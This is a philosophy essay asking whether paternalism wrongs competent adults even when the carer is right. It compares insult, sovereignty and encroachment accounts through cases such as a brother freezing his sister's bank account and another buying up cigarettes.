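# Is unwanted care still wrong when the carer is right? Sovereignty, trespass and insult accounts of paternalism

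## What the dispute is about and how the cases test it

Paternalism is acting on or for another person without her consent because one thinks it will be better for her. Suppose a woman decides to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. Her brother, a bookkeeper who has seen the restaurant's accounts, tells her it will fail within the year. She reads the accounts, hears him out and decides to go ahead. On the morning of the transfer, he rings her bank and pretends to have spotted a fraud, and the bank freezes her account until the offer lapses. The restaurant closes eight months later. He was right, and she still has her savings, but she is furious with him. Moral philosophers disagree about whether her anger is justified, and those who think it is disagree about why.

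A common starting point is the set of three conditions Gerald Dworkin gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically towards another if his act or omission interferes with her liberty or autonomy, she has not consented to it, and he acts or refrains only because he believes that this will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good. The brother meets all three conditions. States can meet them too. *Paternalism and Exclusion* (van Oosterum 2024) gives the example of a government that taxes fried food out of concern for its citizens' health, and so interferes with Frida, who wants her fried chicken and never agreed to the tax.

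Dworkin admits that the interference condition is the hardest to pin down. A father who doubts his daughter's ability to manage money might leave her share to a sibling to spend on her behalf. She had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to say what liberty he has taken from her. The consent condition is weaker than it may look, since a person who never learns of the interference has neither agreed to it nor refused it. The third condition matters most here because it concerns what the carer *believes*. (A "carer" here is anyone who intervenes for another's good, whether a friend, a doctor, a state or a machine.) If the carer meant well, an interference is equally paternalistic whether it helps the person or ruins them. Dworkin also prefers not to make wrongness part of the definition of paternalism, which leaves open whether being right makes a moral difference.

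Most critics of paternalism hold that it is a pro tanto wrong, meaning there is a real moral objection to it that stronger reasons may still outweigh. Lying is a familiar example of such a wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lie is always an abuse of assertion but can still be justified.

The dispute concerns competent adults. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill has in mind people of full age with ordinary understanding, and he makes exceptions for children, the delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. Soft paternalism overrides only choices that are not voluntary enough, a standard that the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg worked out. Hard paternalism overrides voluntary choices as well. The sister knew the facts and nobody was pressuring her, so her brother is a hard paternalist.

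The dispute is among three accounts of what makes paternalism wrong. On the insult account, it is wrong because it rests on or expresses a demeaning judgment of the person helped. Some versions place the fault in the carer's motive. Jonathan Quong, for example, ties paternalism to a negative judgment about the helped person's ability to advance her own interests. Other versions place the fault in what the act expresses. *On the expressive theory of paternalism* distinguishes the two.

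On the sovereignty view, a competent adult has final authority over her personal domain, the matters she has the right to decide, such as her body and major life choices. Uninvited interference in this domain wrongs her even when it benefits her. Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, models this authority on a nation's authority over its territory.

On the encroachment view, drawn from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, paternalism is wrong because the carer takes over a matter that is legitimately another person's to control. He substitutes his judgment or agency for hers, which he can do without forcing her to do anything. Shiffrin's definition also includes the carer's belief that he is in some respect the better judge, which is why Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, treats Shiffrin as a source of the insult view.

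### Mill's argument from error

The best-known argument against paternalism belongs to none of these three views. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, an essay of 1972 with the same title as the encyclopedia entry, reconstructs it from *On Liberty* roughly as follows:

1. Restraint is an evil, so those who propose it bear the burden of proof.
2. The conduct in question affects chiefly the person herself, so they cannot appeal to the protection of others.
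3. They must therefore show that her own good is reason enough.
4. Compulsion either fails to advance her interests or brings evils that outweigh the good it does.
5. So her own good is never a sufficient warrant for compelling her.

The argument depends mainly on premise 4, which Mill defends largely by appeal to who knows what. He says that the most ordinary person can know her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that she cares more than others do about how her life goes. Society has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false and, even when true, are as likely as not to fit the individual badly. When the public does step in, it probably "interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place".

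Mill's fellow utilitarians attacked this premise early. James Fitzjames Stephen complained that nobody had proved that most adults know their interests so well, or pursue them so steadily, that compulsion could never help them. H. L. A. Hart, a far more sympathetic reader, thought that Mill had given the average person the psychology of a middle-aged man with settled desires. Mill himself allowed exceptions when he wrote about government intervention in general. He thought that people who lack cultivation judge its value poorly, and that someone who binds herself irrevocably today may misjudge what will suit her in the distant future. Dworkin concludes that such an argument can support only a presumption against paternalism, since it always depends on the evidence.

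Premise 4 is false in the brother's case. He knows the trade, he has read the accounts, and the transfer would have ruined her. Without that premise, the argument does not reach its conclusion. Repeating that outsiders usually get these things wrong does not help, because the case stipulates that the brother did not.

The stipulation has to be that the sister is better off on balance, after subtracting whatever she loses by being overruled. A defender of Mill might find the missing harm in one of those losses. *On Liberty* also contains what Feinberg calls the "moral muscles" argument, that people develop judgment only by exercising it, so even a well-aimed rescue deprives the sister of some practice. But that loss bears on her own good, and a carer who is right about her good must already have counted it.

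If overruling a person always took more from her than it gave her, no carer would ever be right in the required sense, and there would be no cases to discuss. Some philosophers come close to this view, because they count independence as part of a person's good and doubt that anyone can improve her life by infringing it. Feinberg, a critic of paternalism, thinks Mill showed that overruling a person always involves some loss to her, but could not show that the loss always outweighs the benefit. Mill's treatment of slavery contracts also suggests that the loss is not always greater. He would not let a man sell himself into slavery, and on Feinberg's reading he accepts interference in this case to protect the man from extreme harm.

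Dworkin finds a second line of thought in Mill that does not depend on how likely coercion is to benefit the person coerced. On this view, coercing someone for her own good denies her standing as an independent agent, even when the coercion is wise. The insult, sovereignty and encroachment accounts can all be read as explanations of what this denial consists in.

### The accuracy test

We can test which accounts of paternalism escape Mill's difficulty by supposing that the carer's judgment is true, well supported and reliable. The act stays the same, with the same phone call, the same frozen account and the same sister who has said no. An account of paternalism escapes the difficulty if it still implies that the act is wrong.

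Each part of the stipulation answers a different objection to the brother's intervention. If his judgment were merely true, he might have guessed, and his sister could complain that he had gambled with her affairs. Good evidence removes that complaint. Reliability addresses the objection that, even if he was right this once, a rule letting confident brothers freeze bank accounts would do more harm than good, since nobody can tell sound interventions from unsound ones beforehand. That objection is weaker if the carer has a long and visible record of being right, and it fails if anybody could check the carer's judgment in advance.

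Holding the act fixed also matters because the act may be wrong for reasons unrelated to paternalism. The brother lied to the bank, and lying is a pro tanto wrong whatever its purpose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, lying and force are the main instruments of paternalism, so a Kantian who forbids both has already forbidden most paternalism without objecting to it in particular. An account of what is wrong with paternalism as such has to identify something besides the lie.

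An account is accuracy-insensitive if it finds the same pro tanto wrong whether or not the carer's judgment is correct. This counts in its favour only if there really is a wrong when the carer is right, which many philosophers doubt. Begon (2016), in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, reports a frequent complaint that it is fanatical to object to every paternalistic policy, however slight the restriction and however large the benefit. Peter de Marneffe, one of the critics Begon discusses, does not think that a seat belt law undermines anyone's status as an independent adult. Someone who shares that reaction will regard accuracy-insensitivity as a defect. The test shows what each account is committed to, but readers still have to judge whether that commitment is believable.

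### What a carer can be right about

"The carer is right" can mean at least three things. He may be right about what is good for the person, as when the sister is better off with her savings in the bank. He may be right that she is choosing badly now, because she has read the accounts and talked herself out of believing them. Or he may be right that she lacks the ability to choose well about money.

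A decision can have a bad outcome without being the result of poor judgment. If the restaurant's owner had shown her forged accounts good enough to fool any careful investor, her decision might have been sensible and still have ruined her. As Begon explains, Quong thinks that believing someone blamelessly lacks information involves no negative judgment.

Neither of them entails the third. People with good judgment about money sometimes make bad investments, and the sister may have managed her money prudently for twenty years before her friend asked for some of it. De Marneffe makes the general point that thinking someone is mistaken about what is best for her implies only that her rationality is imperfect, as everyone's is. David Enoch likewise distinguishes the belief that a person will decide badly from the belief that she lacks the ability to decide well, although he thinks evidence settles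 both.

For the insult view, it matters a good deal which of these the carer believes. If the brother thinks only that his sister has made a mistake, he has not obviously judged her in a demeaning way, so the case is a weak test of how the view applies to demeaning judgments that are true. A proper test requires the carer to believe, correctly, that she lacks some ability. But if she cannot understand what an investment is, she is no longer competent to make this choice, and soft paternalism already permits the interference. The difficult cases are those in between, where she is a poor judge, or a much worse judge than the carer, but still competent to decide.

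Being right about all three would still leave open whether the carer is entitled to intervene. In an example from *Identity Threat*, Tina steers Ursula's choice of where to study. Ursula may well concede that Tina is better equipped to make that choice, but she is unlikely to concede that Tina is *entitled* to guide it. Entitlement is not a fact about Ursula's welfare or her abilities, so being right about those does not establish it without further argument.

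### Whether a wrong remains and how much it weighs

Even if an account finds a wrong in what the brother did, it may still have been the right thing to do. Van Oosterum takes from David Owens a distinction between wronging someone and acting wrongly, and illustrates it with a person who helps someone hit by a car and so breaks a promise to meet a friend. The friend has a complaint, though it would have been absurd to keep the appointment.

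People who argue from extreme cases often confuse whether an intervention is justified with whether it wrongs the person. Van Oosterum adapts one such case from Richard Arneson. Tom, who is neither mentally ill nor incompetent, wants to kill himself over some disappointment, perhaps that somebody else adopted the rabbit he had hoped to take home. He knows that he will probably change his mind, and he has refused his friends' appeals. Van Oosterum thinks that stopping him is justified, and it is hard to disagree. It follows that no wrong done to Tom is serious enough to forbid the rescue, but this doesn't settle whether his rescuers wrong him at all.

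Fox holds that paternalism should always give people pause, but that a particular act may be fully justified, leaving no wrong behind. Fox argues that if a friend is feeling especially low, the right thing is to lock away his brandy and his guns, and it would be peculiar to feel remorse afterwards. The example is less decisive than it looks, because a friend in that state may not be choosing voluntarily enough, in which case a soft paternalist could approve too. The act might also be a small wrong even if remorse would be out of place, since a small wrong might call for only an explanation.

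That suggests we can roughly test whether a carer wronged someone, even when he did what he should have done, by asking what he owes her afterwards. If the brother wronged his sister, he owes her an explanation and probably an apology, even though she kept her savings and he might be right to do it again. If he did not wrong her, he can reasonably expect her to thank him once she has calmed down.

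## The smoker's brother and whether a true judgment can insult

The brother who froze his sister's account also lied to her bank, so part of her anger may be about the lie. Fox describes a case with no lie or force. Angus has decided to give up smoking. He has tried before and failed, he tends to give in when he sees his favourite brand, and the first week is the worst. His brother Malcolm thinks Angus will have a much better chance of stopping for good if he gets through that week, so first thing every morning Malcolm buys every carton of the brand in all of Angus's local shops.

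Malcolm violates none of Angus's rights, because anyone may buy cigarettes and Angus has no claim on a shop's stock. Fox adds that Malcolm may even increase his brother's freedom, since Angus wants to stop wanting cigarettes and Malcolm is helping him do it. Fox still regards this as a clear instance of paternalism. His main worry is that Malcolm treats Angus like a child. Malcolm doubts that Angus can carry out his own decision, and works around him instead of talking to him about it.

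The brothers agree about what is good for Angus, and Malcolm doubts only Angus's willpower. This case tests the insult view better than the restaurant case did, because Malcolm thinks there is something Angus is not good at. An addict's lapse may not be voluntary enough for a soft paternalist to object to what Malcolm does. I will therefore assume that Angus would buy the packet knowing exactly what he was doing, and regret it by the evening.

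### Quong's argument from moral status

Jonathan Quong works out a version of the insult view in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). He offers what he calls a judgmental definition of paternalism, which Begon and Fox both set out. One person, A, acts paternalistically towards another, B, if two conditions hold:

1. B faces some decision or situation, and A tries to make it turn out better for B's welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values.
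2. What moves A is a negative judgment about B's ability to decide correctly, or to handle the situation in a way that serves B's good, assuming that B has the relevant information.

By abilities, Quong means practical reasoning, willpower and the management of one's emotions. Neither condition requires force or the violation of a right, so Malcolm's shopping counts as paternalism. So does Quong's example of refusing to lend someone fifty pounds for fear that he will spend it on heroin, even though the lender is entitled to keep the money.

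Quong then argues that paternalism is wrong because of what such judgments do to a person's moral status. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, breaks the argument into steps:

1. If A acts paternalistically towards B, A makes a negative judgment about B's rationality, willpower or emotional control.
2. In making that judgment, A denies that B is A's equal in moral status, or diminishes B's moral status, or does both.
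3. It is wrong to deny that someone is one's equal in moral status, and wrong to diminish anyone's moral status.
4. So paternalism is presumptively wrong.

The two halves of premise 2 give two versions of the argument. In the comparative version, Malcolm presents himself as having the willpower that his brother Angus lacks, and so ranks himself above him. In the non-comparative version, Malcolm treats Angus, a grown man, as if Angus could not, at least for the moment, rationally pursue his own good, which demeans Angus whatever Malcolm thinks of himself.

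Quong accepts that paternalism is sometimes justified. A government may decide that a policy's benefits are large enough, but he thinks it must still count the damage to its citizens' status against the policy. He usually calls this wrong "prima facie", a term often used for an apparent wrong that may turn out not to be one. Turner points out that a wrong that remains after the policy has been justified is better described as "pro tanto", and that most of what Quong writes makes sense only on that reading.

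### When Malcolm is right

Suppose now that Malcolm's judgment is true and not just a guess. Angus has tried to give up smoking six times, and each time Malcolm has watched him buy a packet of his usual brand within a week. Malcolm believes, correctly, that Angus will do the same again if he sees the packet on the shelf.

In *What's Wrong with Paternalism*, Enoch (2016) asks what could be morally objectionable about such a belief if it is true and best supported by the evidence. His question is the source of the justified-belief objection, that holding or acting on a true, well-supported belief about someone cannot wrong her merely because of the belief's content. The objection rests on evidentialism, the view that the evidence alone settles what a person ought to believe. Enoch thinks the evidence settles questions about people's abilities too, so on his view it makes no difference that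 Malcolm's judgment is about his brother's willpower and not just about next Tuesday.

It is hard to see what else Malcolm should have believed. If he had persuaded himself that Angus, after six failures, would easily succeed on the seventh attempt, he would have been deceiving himself, and it would be odd to say that he owed this to Angus. Fox, who agrees with Enoch here, says that we are not morally entitled to have other people think well of us.

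Someone might accept this about beliefs but still object to acting on them. Turner replies that we may learn something about a person's character from his motives, but we do not generally think they determine whether his act is permissible. Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, supports this with an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson. Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner, so he buys what he thinks is poison but is in fact the only cure for her illness. Alfred is a bad man, but he may certainly give it to her. A low opinion of someone's willpower can hardly make it wrong to buy cigarettes if a wish to kill does not make it wrong to hand over medicine.

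The example leaves open whether motives sometimes matter. Cornell mentions discrimination as a possible exception, since an employer's reason for turning someone away can make an ordinary rejection a racial insult. He thinks the motive matters in such cases because it changes what the act means. If so, an insult theorist needs to explain what Malcolm's act means and cannot rely on what Malcolm believes. Enoch instead thinks paternalism can be wrong because the carer acts on a judgment that the other person's autonomy gives the carer reason to disregard.

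Peter de Marneffe makes two further points against the idea that the judgment itself is insulting. The first is that a mistake shows only the imperfect rationality everyone has. This bears directly on Quong's wording, that the carer treats the other person as if she lacked the ability to pursue her own good. Turner objects that noticing someone's errors in using an ability is not denying that she has it. Turner thinks Quong's qualification that she may lack it only temporarily does not help much, because it is unclear why temporarily lacking a power should reflect on a person's moral status any more than failing to use it properly.

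This removes the insult more easily in the sister's case than in Angus's, because Malcolm's judgment is about a standing weakness. When a man has failed at the same point six times out of six, the difference between not using an ability and not having it becomes rather small. But Malcolm can still think the weakness is narrow. Angus may get up at five every day, keep to a budget and easily refuse a drink. Malcolm need only believe that his brother cannot be relied on when there is a packet of cigarettes in front of him.

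According to Begon, de Marneffe also argues that governments constantly substitute their own judgment for their citizens' without anyone thinking it paternalistic, as they do whenever they set a speed limit. A driver may be sure that the road is safe at eighty, but the state does not rely on her judgment. If distrusting people's judgment and substituting one's own were enough to insult them, every speed limit would insult every driver.

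An insult theorist can say that speed limits are different because a driver's speed endangers other people, so it was never hers alone to decide. Cornell suggests another difference when he discusses daylight saving time. The government changes the clocks partly for people's own benefit, but it need not suppose that anybody is a bad judge of when to get up, because a worker who would like to start an hour earlier cannot arrange this by herself if her employer and everyone else keep to the old hours.

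Neither answer is a successful defence of the claim that distrust insults. Cornell's answer covers cases where the government distrusts no one, and not all speed limits are like that, because some drivers do misjudge what is safe. On the other answer, the state does distrust the driver, but this doesn't matter because the decision was not hers alone. That may well be correct, but it implies that the objection to paternalism depends on whose decision it was, as it does on the sovereignty and encroachment views.

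### Treating someone as less than an equal

In reply to the justified-belief objection, Quong argues that Malcolm does wrong by denying that Angus is his equal, and that the belief matters only because it involves this denial. Nobody wants to defend denying people's equality. So if premise 2 is true, a carer who admits to the judgment also admits to the wrong, however good his evidence.

Turner thinks premise 2 is false. The argument works only if equal moral status is something that it is important not to deny and that a negative judgment does deny. Turner doubts that anything meets both conditions. If equal status consisted in equal powers of reasoning and self-control, Malcolm's judgment would contradict it, but no egalitarian thinks people are equal in that way. Egalitarians think everyone deserves the same moral consideration whatever their personal qualities, and Malcolm can believe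 this of Angus while clearing the shelves.

Perhaps equality requires us to treat people *as if* they had equal capacities, although they do not. Turner answers that a carer could reasonably reject that kind of equality, because it would require him to act on an obvious fiction. Malcolm would have to act each morning as though the last six attempts had not happened. People do sometimes have good reason to act on a fiction, but anyone who defends this view has to say what the reason is here. It cannot be that treating Angus as he is lowers his moral status, since that status never depended on his willpower.

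The pretence might instead protect what Turner calls *social* status, which is how other people regard someone and how she regards herself as a result. People are quick to think less of someone for even a minor shortcoming, and a policy that marks out one group as needing help may lower other people's opinion of the whole group. Turner suspects that this is Quong's real concern when he asks his critics whether they can deny that paternalistic policies pose any threat to citizens' status. But a person has moral standing simply as a person, so other people's opinions can threaten only her social standing.

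Damage to social status is a real objection to many policies, but it is not the kind of objection Quong set out to make. It is a harm to be weighed with other harms, and a carer who is right about a person's good has already weighed it. Turner expects the damage to be worse in societies with sharp divisions of class and wealth, and he notes that a government could try to change the attitudes instead of dropping the policy. In Angus's case there may be no damage, because if Malcolm keeps quiet, the shopkeepers will just think that he smokes a lot.

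The comparative version of Quong's argument has an additional difficulty, because it depends on what the carer thinks of himself. Turner distinguishes between a carer's belief that he is better placed than B to decide something for her and a belief that he manages his own life better than B manages hers. Only the second belief ranks one person above the other in the way Quong objects to, and a carer need not hold it. Malcolm may be a smoker himself, who knows what the first week of giving up is like because he has failed nine times. Turner argues that the comparison fits states even less well, because a state has no willpower to compare with a citizen's. Officials do, and some of them look down on the people they govern, but that is a fault in those officials and not a necessary part of paternalism.

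A defender of Quong could drop the judgment and say that Malcolm *treats* Angus as an inferior, whatever he believes. Work on relational egalitarianism gives independent support for separating treatment from belief. Relational egalitarians hold that justice requires people to relate to one another as equals, and some think this means both regarding and treating one another as equals. In *What Relational Egalitarians Should (Not) Believe*, Bengtson and Munch argue that relational egalitarians should give up the requirement about regard. One of their cases concerns Connor, who believes that some people are morally inferior but does not let this affect how he treats them.

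If they are right, the truth of Malcolm's judgment is no longer a problem, because the complaint is not about his judgment. But we then need to know why his conduct is unequal treatment, since buying cigarettes does not in itself treat anyone as an inferior. The natural answer is that Malcolm has taken charge of something that was for Angus to manage, as one does with a child. That is plausible, and it would apply equally to a carer who is right. It also bases the objection mainly on Angus's authority over his own affairs, with the insult following from that.

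### Whether equality raises the standard of evidence

Relational egalitarians can also challenge the justified-belief objection more directly, by arguing that moral considerations affect whether a belief is justified. Philosophers call this idea moral encroachment, which is unrelated to the encroachment view of paternalism. In *Why (not) paternalism?*, Højlund (2022) approaches paternalism from the perspective of relational equality.

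The argument is that believing someone cannot be trusted to run part of her own life means failing to regard her as an equal in agency. Since we ought to regard one another as equals, we need more evidence for such a belief than for an ordinary one. Suppose Malcolm normally believes things once he is 85 per cent sure. He might have to be 95 per cent sure before believing that his brother Angus cannot keep a resolution. If Malcolm had seen Angus fail only twice, he would be believing this too soon, and Angus would have a complaint against him even if Malcolm turned out to be right.

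Both steps are open to dispute. Bengtson and Munch's argument is an objection to the first, because if equality concerns only how people treat one another, a private belief does not violate it. Enoch's argument is an objection to the second. He considers moral analogues of *pragmatic* encroachment, the idea that how much evidence a belief requires can depend on the practical stakes, and concludes that these analogues fail.

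Even if both steps are sound, the argument applies only to carers whose evidence is middling. It explains well why someone can be right about another person and still be at fault for having presumed it. But Malcolm's evidence is six failures in six attempts, and if that is not enough, we can suppose twelve. With enough failures, his evidence will meet any standard short of certainty, and he will be justified in believing that Angus will fail.

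A relational egalitarian might insist that some pro tanto reason against holding the belief remains, however strong the evidence. It is hard to know what Malcolm should do with such a reason, since he cannot forget what he has seen. He could avoid collecting more evidence, and it would be unpleasant of him to keep a spreadsheet of Angus's lapses. But Angus's complaint would then be about prying, and he could make it even if Malcolm never bought a carton.

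The argument also allows an exception. When people are about to jeopardise critical goods, such as their lives, mobility or future autonomy, relational equality sometimes requires paternalistic action and the beliefs that make such action rational. Thirty years of smoking may threaten these goods, even though a single packet does not. If the exception covers smoking, equality would sometimes require Malcolm to believe that Angus will fail.

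### What the act expresses

Cornell drops both belief and motive from the definition of paternalism. On his account, an act is paternalistic if it gives the other person some benefit, not necessarily a net one, and implicitly expresses that the agent knows better than she does what will benefit her. He means this to include cases like Angus's, where the act expresses doubt about someone's willpower. He holds that paternalism is wrong when, and because, what it expresses is insulting.

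Cornell's example is a park ranger who puts up a sign prohibiting climbing on some rocks because she wants to protect the lichens that grow there. The sign closes one of the area's more challenging ledges, where there have recently been accidents. The ranger never thought about the climbers. Cornell thinks the climbers could still plausibly call the policy paternalistic, because people can be paternalistic by accident, just as they can insult someone by accident. He also thinks an account of this kind makes better sense of laws. Some legislators may vote for a motorcycle helmet law to protect riders, others to save on hospital bills, and others because a helmet manufacturer gave them money, so it may be hopeless to look for the motive behind the law.

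Cornell deals with the correct carer more easily than Quong does. Cornell points out that truth does not excuse an insult, though it is a complete defence to libel. A stranger who stops a man in the street to tell him that he is overweight insults him even if it is true. Likewise, reformers who cite psychological research to show that they know better than the public may be correct, and the public may still resent being confronted with it. Malcolm's six-for-six record is therefore no defence. Conversely, Cornell argues that a person who did know best may have no good objection to an intervention if it would have been arrogant of her to assume that she did.

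This last thought comes from what Cornell calls the argument from humility, which holds that everyone makes mistakes about their own good and so should put up with some implied criticism. He would not feel insulted if his wife sometimes made him eat vegetables, but he would if a customer at the next table in a café told him to. In his view, paternalism becomes objectionable when it implies *wholesale* superiority. A limited claim, such as "baked goods are your great vice", is compatible with respecting someone as an equal.

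By this standard, Malcolm may not have insulted Angus at all. He intervenes for only a week, over a weakness Angus would admit to, and if Malcolm smokes too, he isn't claiming to be stronger than his brother. If he had spent years managing Angus's diet, money and girlfriends, the same shopping trips would express something much worse. So on Cornell's account, paternalism can be wrong even when the carer is right, but only when the context makes it insulting. Many critics of paternalism want a broader objection.

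It also matters whether the carer singles anyone out. Cornell cites George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, in which Edward Casaubon leaves his estate to his wife, Dorothea, on condition that she does not marry Will Ladislaw. He did not have to leave her anything, and she remains free to marry whom she likes, but naming that one man makes the will deeply wounding. Turner similarly argues that a legislature passing a general rule makes no judgment about anyone in particular, because it thinks some people will choose badly but does not know which ones. If every shop had to keep its cigarettes under the counter, Angus would get much the same help Malcolm gives him and would have less reason to take it personally.

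Secrecy causes more trouble for Cornell. If Malcolm is discreet, nobody but him knows why the shelves are empty, so it is not obvious that his shopping expresses anything to anyone. Cornell could reply by appealing to his view that what an act means depends partly on how it could be justified. For example, a friend who does not call back seems uninterested until we hear that she was having her wisdom teeth out. Hardly anything except distrust of Angus would make sense of Malcolm's purchases, so perhaps they are insulting even though no one is in a position to grasp the insult. But an insult that nobody receives is a strange basis for a moral objection. Most people who object to Malcolm's conduct would still object if they learned that Angus never found out.

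Fox has the opposite worry, that Cornell's account counts too many acts as paternalistic. It includes any act that someone who knew nothing of the agent's motives could reasonably see as paternalistic. Cornell thinks an explanation does not necessarily remove the wrong, but this is hard to believe in the ranger's case. Once she has added a line about lichens to the sign, the climbers can complain that the first version was unclear, but it is hard to see what else they could object to.

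### Fox on respect and care

Fox thinks Malcolm insults Angus, but he denies that the insult is special. He relies on Stephen Darwall's distinction between two kinds of respect. *Recognition respect* is owed to someone because of a status she has, such as being an autonomous moral agent. *Appraisal respect* is esteem for what someone is good at. Serena Williams deserves far more appraisal respect for her tennis than Fox does for his, but they have the same moral standing and are owed the same recognition respect.

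Fox argues that people can morally demand only recognition respect. If he refused to admit that Williams was a great player, he would be wrong about tennis and she could think him a fool, but she would not be entitled to an apology. He makes an exception for prejudice, as when people discount the achievements and credibility of a whole group. This fits the justified-belief objection well. Malcolm's low opinion of his brother Angus's willpower is accurate, and it is a lack of appraisal respect, so Angus has no claim against it.

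Angus can complain of a lack of recognition respect, but Fox thinks that many non-paternalistic wrongs involve the same lack. A burglar who steals a television also treats its owner as someone whose rights do not count, which on reflection is insulting as well as frightening. Fox considers whether paternalism might be special because a person's own welfare is the most important thing she controls. He answers that this could make the insult worse but not different in kind, and that one could always find an equally bad insult that was not paternalistic.

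Fox argues that care makes the insult milder. He first criticises Quong for leaving care out of his definition of paternalism. A belief about someone's abilities does not move a carer to act unless he also wants something, just as believing the earth is round does not make a person sail to India unless she wants to get there. Quong's definition does not require the carer to want it for the other person's sake, so it would count an impartial utilitarian as a paternalist even if he improved people's lives only to raise total happiness. Fox would restrict paternalism to people who act out of concern for the person they interfere with. Such a carer at least acknowledges that the person matters, which a burglar does not, even one who gives the proceeds to the poor.

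Philosophers disagree about whether Malcolm's being Angus's brother makes his interference less objectionable, but their arguments don't depend on whether his prediction is correct. Munch and Midtgaard (2026), in *How Relationships Mitigate Paternalistic Complaints (When They Do)*, compare a man who secretly moves a stranger's bottle opener out of reach in a park with one who hides his partner's at home. Each man wants the other person to drink less for that person's own sake, but hiding the partner's seems less objectionable. They argue that this is because close relationships involve *joint commitments*, which can make an interference consistent with the other person's will. If the brothers had taken on Angus's attempt to quit as a joint project, emptying the shops might have been part of Malcolm's share. Bengtson and Midtgaard, in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*,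 reject the general claim that closeness makes paternalism less wrong, and argue that expressive accounts cannot support it either. Turner adds that it can hurt more to learn that a friend thinks you need managing, since we hope our friends see us roughly as we see ourselves.

Fox reduces the insult to an ordinary one, softens it, and concludes that it is not the main thing wrong with paternalism. He thinks the most important reason for concern is that carers intrude on matters that are for other people to control. The insult follows from the intrusion, because interfering where someone is normally in charge calls her standing into question.

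That explanation does not fit Fox's own example well. He says that Malcolm violates no right or liberty of Angus's, so it isn't clear what Malcolm has intruded on. It cannot be the shops, and the best candidate is Angus's attempt to give up smoking, which was his own project and which Malcolm has quietly begun to run for him. Fox does not say how a person can have authority over a project like that but no right against someone who changes the circumstances around it.

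### What the insult view has to add

If the insult is only Malcolm's belief that Angus will fail, there is no insult when Malcolm is right and has excellent evidence. Defenders of the insult view have to add something to the belief, and what they add determines which cases the view covers. A higher standard of evidence would count against only a brother who knew Angus less well than Malcolm does. If the insult depends on social status, Angus is insulted only when there are neighbours to think less of him. Cornell's appeal to meaning does allow for a wrong when the carer is right, but a tactful carer with a single, limited aim may avoid it.

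On the version that fits Malcolm best, he fails to respect Angus's standing to manage his own affairs. As long as Angus is competent, that standing doesn't depend on his willpower, so Malcolm can't answer the objection by being right about how much Angus has. But anyone who defends this version has to explain which affairs are Angus's own. The explanation must cover his quitting smoking without also giving him a say over what other customers buy at the corner shop.

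## The foreign fishing boat and Feinberg's sovereignty over oneself

In lectures at Notre Dame Law School in December 1982, Feinberg said that a single foreign fishing boat in a nation's territorial waters infringes its sovereignty, just as a squadron of jet fighters over its capital does. He reused much of the lecture material in his book *Harm to Self* (1986). He agreed that the jets are the more serious infringement, but both enter territory that only the nation has the authority to open or close. He thought a competent adult has the same kind of authority over her own life.

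The boat infringes the nation's sovereignty even if it does some good. Suppose starfish are eating a nation's reefs, and its government has turned down a neighbour's offer to remove them because it expects the outbreak to end by itself. The neighbour's biologists know it won't. They send a boat across at night, the crew kthe starfish, and the next year the nation's fishermen catch twice as much. The government could welcome the larger catch and still protest to the neighbour's ambassador. Feinberg likewise observes that states do not claim a right to impose benevolent interventions on one another, and asks how individuals could claim one.

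### How a person is like a state

Feinberg distinguishes four meanings of personal "autonomy": the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, an ideal of character, and the authority to govern oneself. He is interested in the authority, which, unlike the capacity, does not come in degrees. This distinction helps with the case of Angus, whose brother Malcolm bought up all the local cigarettes to help him stop smoking. Malcolm is right that Angus has little willpower, but willpower is part of his capacity. As long as Angus can decide at all, Malcolm cannot infer that Angus has less authority over his own life than a man with more willpower.

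Feinberg prefers the word "sovereignty" because political "autonomy" usually means something weaker. Britain can grant Scotland or Wales home rule over certain matters and later take it back. The region holds those powers as a privilege, whereas a sovereign state holds its powers by right. Parents give a teenager something like home rule over his pocket money, and may withdraw that control if he spends all the money on the first day. If adults had only home rule over their lives, good evidence that someone was governing her life badly would be a reason to suspend her powers. On Feinberg's model, nobody granted her those powers, so nobody is entitled to suspend them.

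Feinberg says little about where this authority comes from. In practice, only philosophical sceptics doubt that Peru is entitled to govern Peru, and he suggests that "sovereign person" may be as redundant as "sovereign state". He admits he cannot prove the doctrine, and hopes readers will recognise it in attitudes they already have, especially towards themselves.

One objection is that national sovereignty has protected governments that killed their own citizens, and that other states may sometimes be right to step in. Feinberg answers that individuals have a stronger claim to sovereignty than nations do. Outsiders can intervene in a nation on behalf of its people, who have rights of their own. A person's parts are organs, desires and purposes, which have no rights, so nobody can intervene in her life on their behalf.

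A carer might reply that he is acting for the woman she will be at sixty, who seems more like a citizen in need of protection than a liver does. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg gives the present self authority over the future one. Young people may take up smoking because it suits their image of themselves, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. On this view, if their choice is voluntary enough, their later regret gives nobody else the right to overrule it now.

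Arneson also argues that the comparison with nations would protect more choices than Feinberg wants to protect. If the Mexican government based its policies on demonstrable falsehoods, nobody would think this entitled the United States to send in troops to stop it. Feinberg gives individuals less latitude, because he thinks a gross mistake about the facts can make a choice insufficiently voluntary. Taken literally, the comparison would protect any uncoerced choice by a competent adult, however muddled, as long as it did not wrongfully harm anyone else. The fishing boat example therefore doesn't justify Feinberg's qualification, and he needs some further reason for it.

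### What belongs to the domain

Treaties settle most national borders, but nothing similar marks where one person's affairs end and another's begin. Feinberg starts with the body. Other people may not hit a woman, caress her or operate on her unless she consents, so her consent is necessary. Her consent is also sufficient. If she wants an operation that will make her infertile and a surgeon is willing to perform it, the state infringes her authority by forbidding it as wicked or imprudent, as long as no one else's interests are directly involved.

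If her consent were necessary but not sufficient, she would have only a veto. She could refuse the surgeon, but the state could stop him from operating even if she agreed. Feinberg thinks that being sovereign over her body means deciding what happens to it, which includes allowing others to act on it. She still can't force the surgeon to operate, because he has a domain of his own.

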